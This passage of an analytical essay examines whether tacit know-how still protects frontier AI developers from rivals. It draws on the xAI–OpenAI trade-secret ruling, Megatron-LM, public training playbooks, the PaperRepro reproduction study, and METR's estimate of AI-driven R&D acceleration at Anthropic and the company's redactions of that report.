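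The revised complaint relied partly on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. GDN Online reports that Lin found xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any trade secrets in it. She dismissed the case for good in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

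The ruling leaves developers free to hire people for their tacit knowledge. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden, said that xAI had to show OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that even downloaded files were not enough on their own. Engineers carry tacit knowledge, such as a sense of when to abandon a training run, in their heads rather than in files. California, where both companies employ many of their engineers, also refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor, so xAI had few legal ways to keep its staff from leaving.

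## Know-how written into software, guides and AI agents

A developer that can't hire experienced engineers can still get some of their know-how, because engineers write part of it into software and guides that anyone can download. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, now supply some of it on demand. If these sources come to supply enough of it, tacit knowledge will stop being an obstacle, and a rival that hears of a new capability will mainly need chips and data.

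### Megatron-LM and the high school student

NVIDIA published Megatron-LM in September 2019 as the code for an 8-billion-parameter model closely based on OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The code deals with a shortage of memory during training. Each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for the more precise copy of the parameter and the running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model of GPT-3's size therefore needs about 2.8 trillion bytes, enough to fill 35 A100 chips that hold 80 billion bytes each.

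Megatron-LM splits each layer of a model across a group of chips and adds up their partial results. In 2021 NVIDIA's researchers showed how to combine this with placing different layers on different machines and running several copies of the model on different text. OpenAI had not released its software for training GPT-3, so NVIDIA had to work out a good combination itself.

A Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that even a high school student could do the same, given NVIDIA's code and a big enough budget. That now seems about right for GPT-2. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, published code that trained a model of GPT-2's size in 24 hours on eight H100 chips for $672.

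The claim holds less well for GPT-3. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used Megatron-LM code, so even a rich company saved work by downloading it. Sid Black of EleutherAI was glad to have Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, but found them frustrating and slow to adapt. The software gave these teams a way to divide up a model, which OpenAI had needed skilled people to develop, but it didn't cover what to do when training went wrong. Meta's engineers still had to judge when to restart a diverging run.

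### What the training guides spell out

Guides and logs cover some of that know-how. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100 chips. After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The engineers ruled out other causes one by one, then trained a small model with and without slicing its layers across chips, and the sliced version did worse. Every chip had used the same seed for its random starting numbers, so slices that should have started out different were identical. The fix took one line of code, but the team had to start the run over.

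Anyone who has read this account can avoid that bug. It also shows how to look for a fault that produces no error message, which is closer to the judgement that Meta's engineers had to learn for themselves. But a reader still has to notice that a score is suspiciously low, and the team noticed because it had records from its earlier model.

The playbook also helps a newcomer budget compute. The team tested changes on a 1-billion-parameter model, which took about a day and a half to train on eight chips. Tests and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours and the main run 276,480, so the whole project used about 1.6 times as much compute as the final run. Cottier had assumed that replicating GPT-3 would take 2 to 5 times as much. Hugging Face's team was experienced, so its lower figure doesn't show how much compute the guide would save a beginner.

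Earlier in 2025 Hugging Face published another guide, on dividing models among chips, based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips. In it, the company advises developers to keep the slices of a layer within one machine, because chips exchange data much more slowly between machines. According to the log of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, engineers steadied its training by adding a normalisation step to the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, after several other remedies had failed.

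These guides describe models far smaller than those at the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many parameters as SmolLM3. Some of the advice will carry over, but BigScience found that some faults appear only at full scale, so guides based on smaller runs can't cover them.

### Recovering what papers leave out

Most research papers come with no such guide, so software that could fill in the missing details would help rivals more. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PaperRepro, a system that reads a paper and writes working code for its method. They took three categories of tacit knowledge from Collins and gave the system a step for recovering each. The table's last column gives the system's error when they removed that step, first for papers on recommending products and then for papers on data that change over time. The full system's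 errors were 10.8 and 9.9 per cent.

| Kind | What the paper leaves out | How PaperRepro recovers it | Error without this step, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Details the authors expect readers to know from earlier work | Compares the paper with the code of papers it cites | 21.8 and 25.4 |
| Somatic | Choices that come from experience, such as how to keep a calculation stable | Runs its code, studies the results and revises | 49.6 and 52.3 |
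| Collective | Habits shared by a whole field, such as how to prepare data | Reproduces many similar papers and looks for common patterns | 36.9 and 38.7 |

To recover relational knowledge, the system first prompts a language model five times to rank the cited papers by how useful their code would be, and keeps the best few. It then sorts the parts it needs into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write. If two papers offer the same part, it compares their relevance scores, adding 0.15 for code it can reuse unchanged. In one case, it chose reusable code, whose score rose from 0.45 to 0.60, over code that needed changes and scored 0.37. The original paper had also used the reusable version.

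The system then runs the program, compares the result with the paper's, and revises the code until the two are close or it runs out of attempts. For collective knowledge, it practises on 191 older papers, which it sorts into groups with similar methods. It records a pattern if the pattern appears in at least half of a group and improves results on a separate set of papers. Its early notes were simple engineering rules, and later ones included training tricks and design advice.

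Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers published from 2025 onwards. They measured error as the difference between the official program's score and the copy's, divided by the higher score. If the official program scores 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the error is 10 per cent. A copy that doesn't run has an error of 100 per cent. PaperRepro's average error was 10.04 per cent, compared with 34.72 per cent for the best earlier system. Its averages on the ten types of task ranged from 3 to 25 per cent. Every system used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

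This is good evidence that agents can replace a practised researcher in some small-scale work. It's weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the study counts a decision as tacit only if the agent can't settle it from the paper alone but can once it has related code, its own test results and the records of similar papers. Anything the agent never works out is therefore excluded. Much of what the study calls relational knowledge is explicit, since it is in published code.

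The system also depends on code from other papers, which supplied more than 70 per cent of its first draft in the two fields where Li and colleagues traced the draft's sources. Leading AI companies publish little of their code, and a new method has no group of similar papers for the system to learn from.

The published score acts somewhat like the demonstration effect. If an agent's program scores 0.60 where the paper reports 0.80, the gap shows that the program is at fault and that a better one exists. Removing the step that runs and revises the code reduced performance the most, but this took away both the error messages and the target score. Li and colleagues didn't test an agent that could run its code but wasn't given the target score, which would have shown how much the target alone helped.

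### Learning from what experts do

PaperRepro needs written papers and code. An AI model might also learn by watching experts, including those who can't explain what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutors responding to children's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a reply from a novice and a better one from an expert, and asked it to write out the steps experts follow. For comparison, they used a three-step account that other researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

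They then gave the different guides to 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of ten for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average scores were below the experts'.

| Guide the novices read | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
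| GPT-4o's, from the conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations | −0.09 |

Novices who read GPT-4o's best guide did about as well as the experts, by GPT-4o's scoring. The experts evidently knew things they had not managed to say in interviews, as Polanyi would have expected, and GPT-4o found some of these in the experts' replies.

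But the guide mainly made the novices' replies more caring. It told them to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which is easy to do. Their replies were not significantly more useful than those of novices who had read the experts' own account. Experienced tutors who checked GPT-4o's scoring agreed with it strongly on caring but only moderately on usefulness. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and they scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness when it used its guide than when it used general teaching tips. The guide therefore contained some knowledge of mathematics tutoring.

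The method also needs a capable model and enough examples. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, produced guides that didn't help, while two Claude models from late 2025 largely reproduced GPT-4o's results. With only one to three example conversations, GPT-4o's replies were unstable in quality and at or below the experts' level.

The lesson for AI engineering is indirect, because a tutor's reply takes a minute to write and a decision about a training run may take days to prove right or wrong. In principle, a developer could ask a model to extract rules from Meta's OPT-175B logbook, but that covers only one run. The leading companies can use this method on their own engineers' decisions, but they keep the records of their much larger runs private, so rivals have only the few public logs.

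### Agents in the laboratory

AI companies already hand agents work that their engineers used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the research tasks they are given that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October 2026. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of difficult jobs writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

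The training-run result matters most for the sceptic's argument. An agent that can do most of the checking has taken over part of the judgement that Meta's engineers had to acquire while training OPT-175B. But noticing a fault is easier than deciding whether to abandon a run that has already cost millions of dollars, and a success rate for checks doesn't measure how well an agent would make that decision.

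Human skill still matters in writing inference code, because the code must closely fit a particular chip and poor code wastes chips. A rival short of compute needs this skill more than one with plenty, as Moonshot found when it had to turn away subscribers, but it is the skill AI agents are worst at supplying.

An agent with a 46 per cent success rate is more useful if its user can run it several times and tell which attempt worked. If three attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.54³, or 84 per cent. The real figure is lower because an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. A program can identify the successful attempt for some tasks, but others require an experienced researcher, so a newcomer without access to such a researcher gets less from the same agents.

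OpenAI's figures come from its own staff and its own software, which its agents may handle better than they would an outsider's. Public models are improving too. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A rival can buy access to such models or download one that is a few months behind, so agents raise *q*, its chance of success, as other kinds of black-boxing do. In the earlier example, the weak rival stayed out because its *q* was 0.1, but after a demonstration it should try once *q* passes 0.2.

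### Who gets the best agents

The sceptic can reply that the leaders get the best agents first, because a developer uses a new model internally before selling access to it and may never release it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) tried to measure how much this helps a leader. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

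METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up but called this very uncertain. Other reasonable analyses put the speed-up at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times.

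The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at the company's public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

If only the leader speeds up, a follower falls behind quickly. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader that now improves 1.9 times as fast as it used to. If the follower improves at the old rate, it will be almost nine months behind after a year. At 1.4 times the old rate, it will be about six months behind. The gap hasn't widened like this so far. The best open-weight model was three months behind in December 2026, slightly less than the average for early 2026. Either the followers have sped up too, perhaps with the same public agents, or the leaders' extra progress is in models they haven't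 released.

Agents also don't remove the need for compute. PaperRepro could run a program, read the errors and try again because it was copying small models. Nobody can do that with a training run that occupies a whole data centre for months. Agents need compute to run, too, so a rival that uses them to replace some of the skill it lacks needs more of a resource that is already scarce. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at about $23,000. At 250 working days a year, the median comes to $600,000, several times what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher.

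New methods also create new tacit knowledge. When Megatron-LM made it easier to split a model like GPT-3, the leading developers moved on to other problems, such as training models to reason by reinforcement learning. Now they are learning to run large numbers of agents together. The first people to use a new method learn things nobody has written down, so the guides always lag behind. The lag depends on how quickly others can practise, and for reasoning models it was only months.

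Together these replies support a weaker version of the sceptic's argument. A lack of tacit knowledge will seldom stop a well-funded company from building a model that would have been at the frontier two years ago, because most of the know-how for that is now in code and guides. It can still slow a company trying to match today's best model.

### What Anthropic held back

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

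In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report. White accepts in the letter that this makes METR's work hard for others to check.

Anthropic disclosed that AI help had probably made its progress much faster, but withheld the details. It would have had little reason to do this if it believed that rivals mostly needed the bare fact. Its choice suggests that it thinks the details are more useful to them, which supports the sceptic against Wiener.

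But the redactions also count against the idea that the valuable knowledge is tacit. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the report, METR saw figures on different stages of training, the compute used in each area, internal test scores and forecasts for a future model. This is all explicit knowledge, and publishing it would not harm Anthropic if rivals could learn nothing useful without working beside its engineers.

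Some of the withheld material may also be closer to a demonstration than to a recipe. A rival would learn from an internal test score what is possible, but not how to achieve it. Rivals would also learn where to invest from a figure showing that one kind of training had been worth using ten times the usual compute, even if it left out every technical setting. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A rival may gain most from something between the bare fact of success and the technical details, namely which of a dozen plausible efforts worked.

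One company's decision to keep secrets is weak evidence of how valuable they are. Companies protect commercial information by habit, and outsiders can't rule out that some of the redactions spare Anthropic embarrassment. Releasing the bare fact may also have done Anthropic little harm, because people could already guess it from public models and from what OpenAI and Anthropic had said. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. A rival with the same tables might therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

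Mowshowitz had expected something like the speed-up METR reported but was surprised at how many others had not, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. A rival that had shared that view now has a reason to spend far more on agents for its researchers, though METR's report doesn't show which work to give the agents.
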